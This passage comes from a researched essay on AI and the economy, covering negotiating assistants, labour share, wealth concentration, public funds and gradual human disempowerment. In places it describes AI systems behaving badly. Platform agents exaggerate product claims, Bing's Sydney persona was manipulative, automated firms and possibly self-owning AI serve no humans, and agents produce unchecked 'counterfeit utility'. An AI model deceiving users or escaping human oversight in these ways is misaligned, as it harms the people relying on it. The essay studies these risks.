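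People could also lose out when their assistants negotiate against more capable models. Suppose Priya would pay up to 150 dollars for a hotel room and the hotel would accept 90. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so they are bargaining over how to divide 60 dollars. If the hotel's model is better at guessing her limit, they may settle on 140 instead of 120. Since 140 is within her budget, she has no obvious reason to complain. If better negotiators cost more, rich people could gain an advantage in bargaining on top of the weight their spending already has. This matters much less where several hotels compete, because even a weak negotiator can book the hotel next door if it charges 95 dollars.

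### When platforms compete for the assistant

Competition might also help with sponsored rankings. Instead of using one booking site's assistant, Priya could have her own agent ask many sites for their best offer. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market with language models and Amazon product data. The product the user was known to like was among the candidates about 20% of the time when the user had to pick one platform first, and nearly 90% of the time when an agent asked every platform.

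But the platforms also competed in how they described their products. A third of the offers came from platforms that exaggerated, and those offers took 73–78% of the top positions. When the agent tracked whether each platform's earlier claims were true, their share fell to 36–41%, close to the third we would expect if exaggeration gave no advantage.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) use a related mathematical model in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* to work out when users gain from having more platforms. If the agent doesn't track past claims, every platform may end up describing its product as a perfect match, and the agent can only choose at random. If it does track them, users are sure to gain once the benefit of a wider choice exceeds two losses. One comes from having to learn which platforms exaggerate. The other arises when platforms keep changing how much they exaggerate,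 which makes old records misleading.

The loss from learning grows with the number of platforms and shrinks with the number of purchases. In the simplest case it is at most *n/T*, for *n* platforms and *T* purchases, on a scale where the best possible product is worth 1. With 10 platforms, this limit is 0.5 after 20 purchases and 0.05 after 200. A household might buy groceries 200 times in a few years, but it won't book flights to the same city that often. When Zheng and colleagues ran their model on Amazon data, tracking claims helped, but users on average still did worse than if they had stayed with their original platform. Some of the researchers on both papers work for Tencent, which runs large platforms.

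### Loyalty, disclosure and ownership

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with disloyal agents. The duty of loyalty requires everything an agent does in that role to benefit the principal, the person the agent acts for. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The agent may not charge the full $10,000 and keep the difference. The duty spares the principal from having to list every kind of cheating in advance. Riedl and Desai want developers to make loyalty part of aligning a shopping agent, which would rule out buying a $450 item when the same one is available for $425.

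One difficulty is that the law controls human agents partly by making them pay for misconduct, and a program has no money to lose, so the duty would have to fall on the company that runs it. A booking site could reply that it is a shop and not Priya's agent, and that a supermarket doesn't have to tell customers when the one across the road is cheaper. This is a fair reply for an assistant that plainly belongs to a shop, but a much weaker one for a general assistant like ChatGPT, which people ask what to buy and where. Loyalty to the user also doesn't protect anyone else, since even a perfectly loyal assistant might reserve rooms in six hotels and cancel five of them the night before.

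Disclosing sponsorships would demand less of companies. Wu and colleagues think that assistants that hide a sponsorship may already be breaking American rules against deceptive advertising. But in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books, labels and a warning hardly reduced the share of people who chose what a persuasive chatbot was promoting. A label also shows Priya only that an airline paid, not that another flight costs half as much. Requiring the assistant to show the cheapest comparable flight beside any sponsored one would help her more, but regulators would then have to decide which flights are comparable.

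Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, go further and propose that each person own and control her agent. The agent would keep her private information on her own device where possible and deal with platforms for her. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, because no booking site would write the agent's instructions. But the agent would be no harder to fool, and would still depend on what platforms choose to show it.

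Someone also has to pay for the assistant. Ji and colleagues modelled a single company that sells an AI service through both subscriptions and advertising. They found that advertising can fund useful service for people who would get none under subscriptions alone. But it can also make subscribers worse off, including those who never see an advertisement. The company lowers the quality of its middle plans to make them a less attractive alternative to the ad-free plan, which lets it charge more for that plan without improving it. In some cases, consumers as a whole do best when advertising is limited but not banned. Competition would probably make it harder to raise prices this way, but companies would still have to cover the cost of running the models. People who can't afford their own assistant would therefore have to use one that someone else pays for.

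## Who can still pay when machines do most of the work

Whether people can pay for their own assistants, or for anything else, depends on their income, which for most people is mainly wages. In the automated economy McAllester describes, nobody earns wages from production or management, so almost everyone would have to live on income from what they own or on money somebody gives them.

### Where spending power comes from

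National income goes either to people who work or to people who own capital, which here means everything else that earns money, such as machines, land and company shares. The labour share is the part that pays for human work, and the capital share is the rest. A group's share of the country's spending power is

*labour share × its share of wages + capital share × its share of capital + transfers*

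where transfers are the benefits the group receives minus the taxes it pays, as a share of national income. The formula ignores borrowing and spending from savings, and it assumes that every dollar of capital earns the same return.

Suppose the poorer half of a country earns 25% of all wages, owns 2.5% of all capital and receives no transfers. The table shows the poorer half's share of national income when the labour share is 60% and when automation has reduced the labour share to 10%. In the last row, a public fund has also taken over a fifth of every owner's capital and pays everyone the same dividend.

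| | From wages | From own capital | From the fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share 60% | 15% | 1% | – | 16% |
| Labour share 10% | 2.5% | 2.25% | – | 4.75% |
| Labour share 10%, with fund | 2.5% | 1.8% | 9% | 13.3% |

The 25% is an assumption, but the 2.5% is the share of American household wealth that the poorer half held in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that the richest 1% held 31.7%, nearly as much as the bottom 90% combined. These figures are estimates because the detailed household survey behind them takes place only every three years and statisticians have to fill in the quarters between, as the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains.

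The example also simplifies who is poor, since the people with the least wealth aren't always those with the lowest wages. A young doctor with student debt may have less wealth than a retired cleaner who owns her home. A home saves its owner rent but doesn't pay her an income. The poorer half held only 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). If they received 1.1% of all capital income, their total in the second row would be about 3.5%.

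The poorer half could have a smaller share of the economy and still be able to buy more. If automation made the economy ten times bigger, 4.75% of it would buy almost three times as much as 16% did before. They would have less to spend only if the economy grew to less than about 3.4 times its old size. But their wants would have less than a third of their former influence on what firms produce, and they would find it harder to outbid richer people for things machines can't make more of, such as land.

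### What full automation does to wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. The model divides all work into tiny tasks of differing complexity. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a level of complexity that rises over time. Production needs all the tasks, and doing more of one doesn't make up well for doing less of another.

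Wages in this model depend on whether workers are scarce. Suppose there are 100 workers and 300 machines, each able to do the same amount of work, and production needs equal amounts of every task. If machines can do half the tasks, firms are short of workers for the other half and pay them well. If machines can do 90% of the tasks, the remaining 10% need only 40 workers. The other 60 have to do work that machines can also do, and no firm will pay them more than a machine costs. Because they would take any of the other 40 jobs that paid more, everyone's wage falls to that level. Wages can recover if owners keep building machines. Once there are more than 900, the remaining 10% of tasks need more than 100 workers, and workers are scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

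The simulations cover four scenarios. In the first, there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines take over a steady fraction of them, and wages rise forever at roughly the pace of the past century. In the next two, human tasks have a maximum complexity, which machines reach in 20 years or in five. Output then grows up to ten times faster, but wages collapse. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that wages in the 20-year scenario rise at first and collapse before automation is complete. In the last scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks but leaves many harder ones, so wages collapse and later recover. The results depend crucially on how hard the hardest human tasks are for a machine, which nobody knows.

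Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but not about the labour share. He assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is a bottleneck, because the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it. A fixed number of people can't do ever more work, so machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Other work, perhaps including the arts and hospitality, is supplementary, and firms may leave some of it to humans.

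In both kinds of work, no firm will pay a worker more than it would cost to replace them with compute. Suppose that cost is $40,000 a year. If compute then grows a hundredfold, output also grows about a hundredfold in Restrepo's model, but the worker's wage can't rise above $40,000. Labour's share of income therefore approaches zero even if nobody takes a pay cut.

This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. If replacing people takes as much computing as their brains do, total computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match 8 billion people. At the rate of growth since 2007, that would take roughly 30 years. More efficient AI systems could make this much faster, because a job may need much less compute than a brain uses.

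Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce things in the old way and earn more. He grants that this argument fails if production needs scarce resources other than the workers' skills, such as land, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. His model starts from an economy with no computers, whereas Korinek and Suh's workers start out with machines that make them more productive and lose this advantage when machines can do everything. This is the main reason wages can collapse in their model but not in his.

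His result also doesn't protect every worker. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. But if compute is plentiful and AI developers are still working out how to automate each job, firms can replace people as soon as a method works, so someone with a skill that machines can't yet copy may earn a large premium for years and then lose it within a month.

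### Who ends up owning the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that accumulating capital lowered the return on it in the past, because machines needed workers. A third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands, so as hammers became plentiful, the return on each fell and the people who could swing them earned more. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour in the United States. But if robots can do all the work, a robot can keep being useful however many others there are.

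Income would then be about as unequal as wealth. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. For publicly traded shares in the United States, the coefficient is well over 0.9, and Trammell and Patel expect shares to gain more from automation than a cheap house in Kansas City would.

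They also expect the gap to keep widening, because rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. Some of the fastest-growing companies are private, and only large investors can buy into them. If one family's wealth grows by 6% a year and another's by 4%, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's doubles about every 36 years. The second family would no longer be able to catch up by earning high wages.

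Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that even if machines could replace most workers, the labour share would fall near zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or capital grew forever relative to labour. He goes too far in saying that perfect substitution alone would make labour worthless, since a person could still earn what a machine earns for the same work. But he makes a good case against endless growth. Investors build more machines only if the return covers both depreciation and the reward they want for waiting, which he puts at 3–5% a year. If a machine earns 20% of its price each year and loses 15% of its value, investors get 5%. If more machines push the earnings down to 17%, investors get 2% and stop expanding. Rapid progress in AI makes them more likely to stop, because new models quickly make older hardware and software obsolete.

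Albrecht therefore thinks the capital share could plausibly settle at, say, 60% or 70%. Even at 70%, the poorer half in the table would have only 9.25% of national income without a public fund, down from 16%.

### Whether the economy would run out of customers

In an economy without wage earners, the money that firms no longer pay to workers goes to owners, who can spend it. The economy would therefore not have to collapse for lack of buyers, though many people think it would. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods. Workers earn 60 and spend it all, and owners earn 40, of which they consume 20 and invest 20. Automation then reduces workers' income to 10 and raises owners' to 90. If owners still consumed 20 and invested 20, firms would sell only 50 units and would cut production, but they would sell all 100 if owners consumed 40 and invested 50.

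In *Alex Imas*, an episode of the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, the behavioural economist Alex Imas described what a collapse would require. Owners would have to spend a smaller fraction of extra income than workers do, and eventually stop wanting more. Interest rates would have to be unable to fall far enough for investment to replace the missing consumption. The central bank and the government would also have to fail to make up the difference. Imas concluded that AI probably won't shrink the economy in this way. He doubted that rich people would run out of wants, because people also value exclusive things and other people's approval. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, added that rich people might want to explore the universe, which would use a lot of resources.

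In *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?* (February 2026), McGeever warned that weak growth in household incomes might undermine consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of American GDP. Rising asset prices had helped to keep consumption up so far, but the saving rate had fallen to 3.5%, and he thought Americans outside the richest tenth might find it increasingly hard to keep spending. He also reported that four technology companies planned to spend about $650 billion on AI that year. Such investment can replace some of the demand that workers no longer provide.

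Automation also poses a slower danger on the supply side. Young people save part of their wages for retirement, and these savings help pay for new machines. If automation cuts their wages, they will save less, and the economy could end up with advanced technology but too little capital to use it well. Owners could prevent this by investing more themselves.

An economy can therefore keep running without most people's spending, but it would mainly serve owners. Firms would build what owners wanted to consume, as in the food-and-computing economy where one person's computing took 91% of the resources. Owners would also decide how much to invest and in what, which affects what everyone can buy later. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, thinks AI would do more harm in today's America, where a few billionaires already have enormous wealth and political influence, than it would have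 done in the more equal America of the 1950s.

The group of owners can change, however. Trammell and Patel expect most wealth to pass eventually to those who start out rich, save patiently and bind their heirs to do the same. Some family trusts already limit how quickly descendants can spend their inheritance, and charitable foundations can last for centuries. If such institutions kept growing, production would partly follow the instructions of people who had died long ago.

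### Jobs and wages up to late 2026

The American labour share fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) traces the same series, which covers businesses outside farming, from 1947. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. If the labour share in the formula falls from its 1960 peak to its 2026 level, with everything else as in the first example, the poorer half's share of income falls from 17.4% to 14.4%.

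A broader measure shows a similar decline. Pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026), and 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Most of the decline in labor's share of income happened before AI could have had much effect. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* attributes the long decline largely to weaker unions and companies moving factories abroad, and lists AI only as a possible recent cause. In Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon,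 says the surprising productivity gains so far also predate AI.

American employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, according to *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%*, UA.News' summary of Fortune's reporting. In September 2026 they added only 29,000. But unemployment was just 4.2% that month, and we would expect it to be much higher if firms were replacing people on a large scale. The number of foreign-born workers had also fallen by more than a million since January 2025 as immigration policy tightened. The combination of slow hiring and low unemployment fits better with a shortage of new workers, although AI may be reducing hiring too.

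The data don't yet show the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, but they can't rule it out, because wages in those scenarios rise for a while before they collapse. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs expect a milder effect. They estimate that if AI raises productivity by 15%, it could displace 6–7% of jobs while firms adopt it, and that it will also create new jobs.

### Why human work might keep its value

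Even very capable machines may leave bottlenecks that need human work. Suppose a building project takes ten hours of human work, and machines take over nine of them, leaving one. If customers then want ten times as many projects, builders will work as much as before and may earn more. If customers want only three times as many, builders will work 30% of their old hours. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could even rise while human work is still a bottleneck, but they don't expect this to last.

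Customers may also prefer a human even when a machine could do the work. The labour share is, in effect, the part of all spending that ends up paying for human work. If people always spent a third of their income on live music, human teachers and the like, the labour share couldn't fall much below a third, however capable machines became. Korinek and Suh call such jobs, including those of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs". They find that if there are enough of them, wages can keep growing even when full automation is possible.

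Restrepo doubts that people would insist on human workers for long. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. He is probably right about medicine, since parents mainly want the child to recover. His argument is weaker for a concert or a chess tournament, where people pay partly for who performs. But customers need money to pay for human performances, so if a few owners have most of the income, musicians will mostly play what those owners like.

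Slow adoption could protect workers for a time. A machine that can do a job may still cost more than the person doing it, and in Restrepo's model, scarce compute alone can delay automation after it becomes technically possible. Korinek and Suh calculate that deliberately slowing automation could raise wages considerably, but the economy would lose a growing fraction of its output. A government could instead allow automation and share the extra output.

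### Giving people something to spend

In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, the inequality researcher Milanovic (2026) lists three ways to share the gains from AI. Governments could guarantee an income to people who lose their jobs, give every citizen shares in the leading AI companies, or nationalise those companies and pay their profits to citizens through a public fund. He notes that the last two distribute money similarly but give control to different people.

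An income payment can also distribute money the same way a fund does. A 20% tax on all capital income, paid out equally, would give the poorer half in the table the same 13.3% it gets from the public fund. In both cases people decide what to buy, so firms have a reason to make what poorer people want. But with the tax, private owners still choose what to build and which technologies to develop. The payments also depend on the government staying willing to make them. Milanovic worries that living on a guaranteed income might be psychologically or socially harmful, even if it solves the economic problem.

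Giving people capital provides income that doesn't need a new budget every year. In 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large companies contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and that every American adult receive cash and shares (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*). If all of this went out as shares and nobody sold any, the public would own a fifth of these companies after about nine years. But many people would sell, and someone who sold her shares to pay off a debt might have no wages to rebuild her savings with. Milanovic would therefore forbid people to sell their shares, which would protect their future income but override what some of them want now.

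Shareholders can also have a say in what companies do, but only if their shares carry votes and they use them. When a public fund holds the shares, whoever runs the fund has that say. If citizens elect the fund's managers or set its rules, the managers could act on wants that people don't express by shopping, such as a wish for safer AI or for fewer products that trap their users. Officials who run the fund without much oversight will follow their own preferences instead.

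Diamant reports that nearly 70% of Americans surveyed by the polling firm Verasight in June 2026 supported requiring AI companies to transfer half their stock to a fund. Support was 64% when respondents were told that Senator Bernie Sanders backed the plan. The proposal is far from becoming law, and its effect would depend on what share of all capital AI companies came to own. If they owned a fifth of all capital, transferring half their stock would give the fund a tenth. With a 10% labour share, the poorer half's share would then rise from 4.75% to about 9%.

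Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital itself, which would raise money and reduce the largest fortunes. They would tax large inheritances especially, because people seem to save less for their heirs than for their own future, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving. A tax on land and other natural resources would do even less damage, since nobody can move land abroad. But natural resources earn only about 5% of global income, so taxing away all of those earnings and dividing them equally would give the poorer half of the world 2.5% of global income.

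Albrecht's objection to capital taxes is strongest while people still work. Investors who need a certain return after tax will build fewer machines until each one earns more, and workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. Trammell and Patel agree that a capital tax would slow growth, especially in an automated economy, where growth comes from saving. They think slower growth is worth accepting to limit inequality. The harm to wages should fade as machines stop depending on workers, so a capital tax makes more sense late in automation than early on. However, moving capital abroad would become easier, because robots could work anywhere, including places with few people or little education. Countries would need to agree on taxes just when each had more to gain by undercutting the others.

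They also propose making rich people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year. This would stop the most patient savers from gradually owning everything, but it would do little by itself to make firms produce what poorer people want. Owners would buy more for themselves sooner, unless they could meet the minimum by giving money away.

Most of these proposals also cover only people in one country. Poor countries have been catching up by combining their plentiful labour with imported machines and knowledge. If production no longer needs that labour, Trammell and Patel expect a country's income per person to depend mainly on how much capital it already has. An American fund could restore much of an unemployed Ohio driver's spending power, but a garment worker in Bangladesh whose factory had closed would receive nothing from it.

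## What steers an economy that no longer depends on people

A public fund or an income payment lasts only as long as a government is willing to maintain it. Governments have had practical reasons to look after their citizens, who work, pay taxes and serve in the army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies and cultures have served people for similar reasons, and that AI could remove these reasons even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans to seize power.

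### Six premises

Kulveit and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with what people want today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, the implicit alignment disappears and explicit steering gets weaker.
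4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Economies, states and cultures influence each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them fail together, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, possibly for good.

Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she usually has money because somebody wants her work. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate how much they benefit from this mutual need, because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

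When people deliberately try to steer the economy, they often rely on its need for their work and spending. A strike hurts an employer only if the strikers are hard to replace, and a boycott hurts a company only if the boycotters' spending matters to it. An industry that struggles to recruit because people think it is harmful could use AI systems instead.

The argument about voting is less direct, since people can vote without a job. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI systems to advise on, draft and interpret laws, until voters and even ministers can't follow what they are deciding. Machines could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

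Cultural ideas used to spread only through people, so a belief that led its followers to starve tended to die out with them. If AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas, an ideology hostile to humans would no longer need many human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a fairly harmless early example. In 2023, a moody and sometimes manipulative persona called Sydney appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make even another company's model behave like Sydney.

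Failures could spread because power in one area can be used to gain power in another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying, which helps it replace more of them. Remedies can also shift a problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they want again, but they now depend on the government for their living, and its tax revenue no longer comes from them.

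### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs although the economy as a whole is rich.

A household could suffer absolute disempowerment even if its income rose. Suppose it earns 40,000 dollars a year and spends 20,000 on food, housing and energy. Its income then doubles to 80,000, but AI-run companies bid up the prices of land and electricity until the same necessities cost 100,000. The household can no longer afford them, even if films and medical advice have become almost free.

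This would require not only automation but also machines outbidding people for scarce resources and governments allowing it. Governments could instead reserve farmland or electricity for households. Relative disempowerment could happen even with such protections, because people's share of the economy shrinks whenever the rest of it grows faster than what they control.

Neither outcome has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Under this definition, citizens who are poor but can still vote out their government would not be permanently disempowered.

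### States that can live without taxpayers

Political scientists already study governments that don't need much from their people. A rentier state is funded largely by income from something like oil rather than by taxes on its citizens' work. The usual explanation is that such a government can keep taxes low and buy off its rivals, so its citizens have less reason to hold it to account.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to put many governments in this position. Suppose a government can spend 100 million dollars on technical colleges or on data centres. The colleges' graduates will pay an extra 120 million in taxes over their careers, and the data centres will bring in 110 million. A government that cares only about revenue builds the colleges. If machines then take the graduates' jobs, the colleges bring in nothing, and the government loses 100 million instead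 of gaining 20 million.

Voters can still insist that governments fund colleges. Rich democracies already spend heavily on retired people, most of whom will never work again. But pensioners have allies among workers, who expect to retire themselves, and nobody knows how generous a democracy would be if hardly anyone worked. The incentive Drago and Laine describe makes pleasing citizens more expensive, but not impossible.

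How much this matters depends partly on whether the "resource curse", the supposed harm that natural wealth does to a country, is real. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and finds good evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. A statistical review of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harmed democracy.

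Some evidence supports the link with taxes too. In a field experiment in Indonesia's Blora district, people monitored officials more when the researcher emphasised taxation, but not when she emphasised windfall income. Ross considers the evidence from cross-country comparisons rather fragile, partly because governments hide what they earn from oil.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the whole idea in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over a long period, with some data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources, and many of their results suggested a benefit. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that oil became politically harmful only after governments nationalised it in the 1970s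 and began collecting most of the profit. When Ross and Andersen allowed for a change after 1980, Haber and Menaldo's result no longer held.

Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, judge that researchers may be further from agreement in this dispute than they were a decade earlier. One reason is that oil's effect on politics seems to vary with a country's institutions. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, used a Brazilian rule that distributes offshore oil royalties among municipalities almost at random, and found that the money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, found that a huge oil discovery had not transformed Guyana's politics in the way the theory predicts. They trace the country's problems to older ethnic divisions and winner-take-all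 elections.

Norway is the best-known counterexample. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its public fund is now worth more than 300,000 dollars per citizen. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, also found that oil affects countries differently. Drago and Laine take these results to mean that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can share a windfall. However, oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and most Norwegian adults work, so Norway is weak evidence about a country that no longer needs workers.

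Drago and Laine also compare two autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The research they cite attributes the difference to how much the rulers feared a revolt. Drago and Laine think that AI surveillance and cheap drones would remove this fear, so an autocrat with AI income would have less reason to follow Oman's example.

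The resource curse is an imperfect guide to AI. An oil state still needs soldiers and officials, but AI might replace them, which would make the problem worse. But oil's clearest effect is to keep autocrats in power, and Ross finds its effect on existing democracies ambiguous, so the evidence is more worrying for China than for the United States. Unlike oil fields, AI companies can also lobby politicians or move abroad, so a government that depends on taxing them may end up serving them.

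If a state no longer depended on its citizens, its own aims would shape production. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to push these aims towards military and economic strength. Such an economy might build many weapons and data centres that nobody wanted for their own sake.

### When companies sell to each other

Companies may not need human customers, because they can sell to each other. In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" in which companies automate to work faster, and then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. Eventually the companies supply each other with everything they need. They then have no "production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being", according to the passage quoted by Kulveit and colleagues.

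Suppose a mine sells ore to a factory, which makes robots and sells them to the mine. Together they start the year with 100 robots and end it with 120, after replacing those that wore out. If they put every new robot to work and keep growing at this rate, they will have about 9,500 after 25 years, and no person will have received any goods from them. GDP will still have grown, because statisticians count new machines as investment.

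If the owners instead spent five robots' worth of output on themselves each year for every hundred robots they had, the business would grow by 15% a year and have about 3,300 robots after 25 years. Companies that gave people nothing would therefore outgrow those that paid dividends, at least until ore or electricity ran short. But human owners could demand dividends at any time, and if they choose to wait, the robots still serve them as savings. The loop would serve nobody only if the people entitled to its output were unable to claim it or knew too little to try.

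An AI system could also own the output. Scott Alexander described automated companies forming self-sufficient parts of the economy in his 2016 post *Ascended Economy?*, and Kulveit and colleagues cite him for the idea that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Current proposals are more modest. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, suggests having them act through "A-corps", companies with human owners, who would not be inclined to let an AI system spend the assets as it liked. The paper considers the objection that A-corps would hasten human disempowerment. It answers that the returns from automation have to go somewhere in any case, which is true but doesn't address the objection, since the objection is about where they go.

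The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an even emptier result in *Superintelligence* (2014). Competition might gradually eliminate consciousness, leaving a technologically advanced civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy anything. He called this a Disneyland without children. In an economy run for conscious AI systems, by contrast, somebody would benefit even if humans did not. Here too, prices alone wouldn't be enough to tell the two apart.

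### Output that nobody can check

People could also get very little from the economy even if they still directed it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) starts from the premise that the cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because verification takes an expert's time and some mistakes come to light only after years. Chatbots and image generators caught on early partly because users can judge a short answer or a picture in seconds, whereas a ten-year investment plan takes much longer to judge.

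Suppose a company sells building inspection reports for 100 dollars each. A correct report is worth 150 dollars to the buyer, and a wrong one costs her 400. At first the company produces 100 reports a year and an engineer checks them all, so sales are 10,000 dollars and the reports are worth 15,000 dollars to buyers. Then AI agents produce 1,000 reports a year, but the engineer can still check only 100. If 30% of the unchecked reports are wrong, the average unchecked report does 15 dollars of harm. Sales rise to 100,000 dollars, but the total value to buyers falls to 1,500.

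Catalini and colleagues call such output "counterfeit utility", and an economy full of it a "Hollow Economy". They also expect fewer people to be able to check AI output. Junior engineers learn by doing routine work, so a firm that automates this work trains fewer senior engineers. Senior engineers, meanwhile, turn their expertise into training data for their replacements. Firms could use one AI system to check another, but both may miss the same errors.

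This theory has not been backed by measurements of how much counterfeit utility exists, and its result depends on buyers not finding out. In the example, people whose roofs leaked would sue or warn others, and the company would have to hire more engineers. Catalini and colleagues want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, and think that better verification could enormously expand useful work. Their argument applies best where harm is slow or hard to trace. It also applies to owners, who may know as little as buyers do about what their own agents are doing.

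### Blaming growth instead of automation

Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's economy serves people fairly well. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) deny this in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They point out that billions of people can't meet their essential needs, and that humanity has crossed seven of the nine environmental limits that researchers call planetary boundaries. They blame an economy organised around growth, and argue that AI systems built in such an economy will share its faults.

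Their alternative is satisficing, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any one goal to the extreme. Everyone would have enough food, healthcare and housing, and total resource use would stay within environmental limits. They would enforce this with caps on energy and materials, including limits on computing. They also want to govern AI as a commons, turn the main AI companies into non-profits, and favour AI tools over agents that act on their own.

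The pursuit of economic growth affects AI indirectly, through companies that need rising profits and governments that want a bigger economy than their rivals. Developers train models to predict text, complete tasks and please users, not to increase GDP. The claim that developing advanced AI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth is therefore too strong.

The two papers also disagree about what would help. If an economy stopped growing but machines did all the work, its government still wouldn't need its citizens, so the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain. A job guarantee, which O'Neill and colleagues prefer to a basic income, wouldn't remove that danger. It would give people something worthwhile to do, but the government would be employing them by choice and could stop. By O'Neill and colleagues' account, a fast-growing economy that still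 needed human workers could wreck the climate even if it employed everyone.

Resource caps could help with both problems, since limiting how much electricity data centres use would also stop them from outbidding households for it. But a state has to enforce the caps, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind others. Both papers therefore rely on international agreement, but neither explains how to reach it.

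### Who would still be in charge

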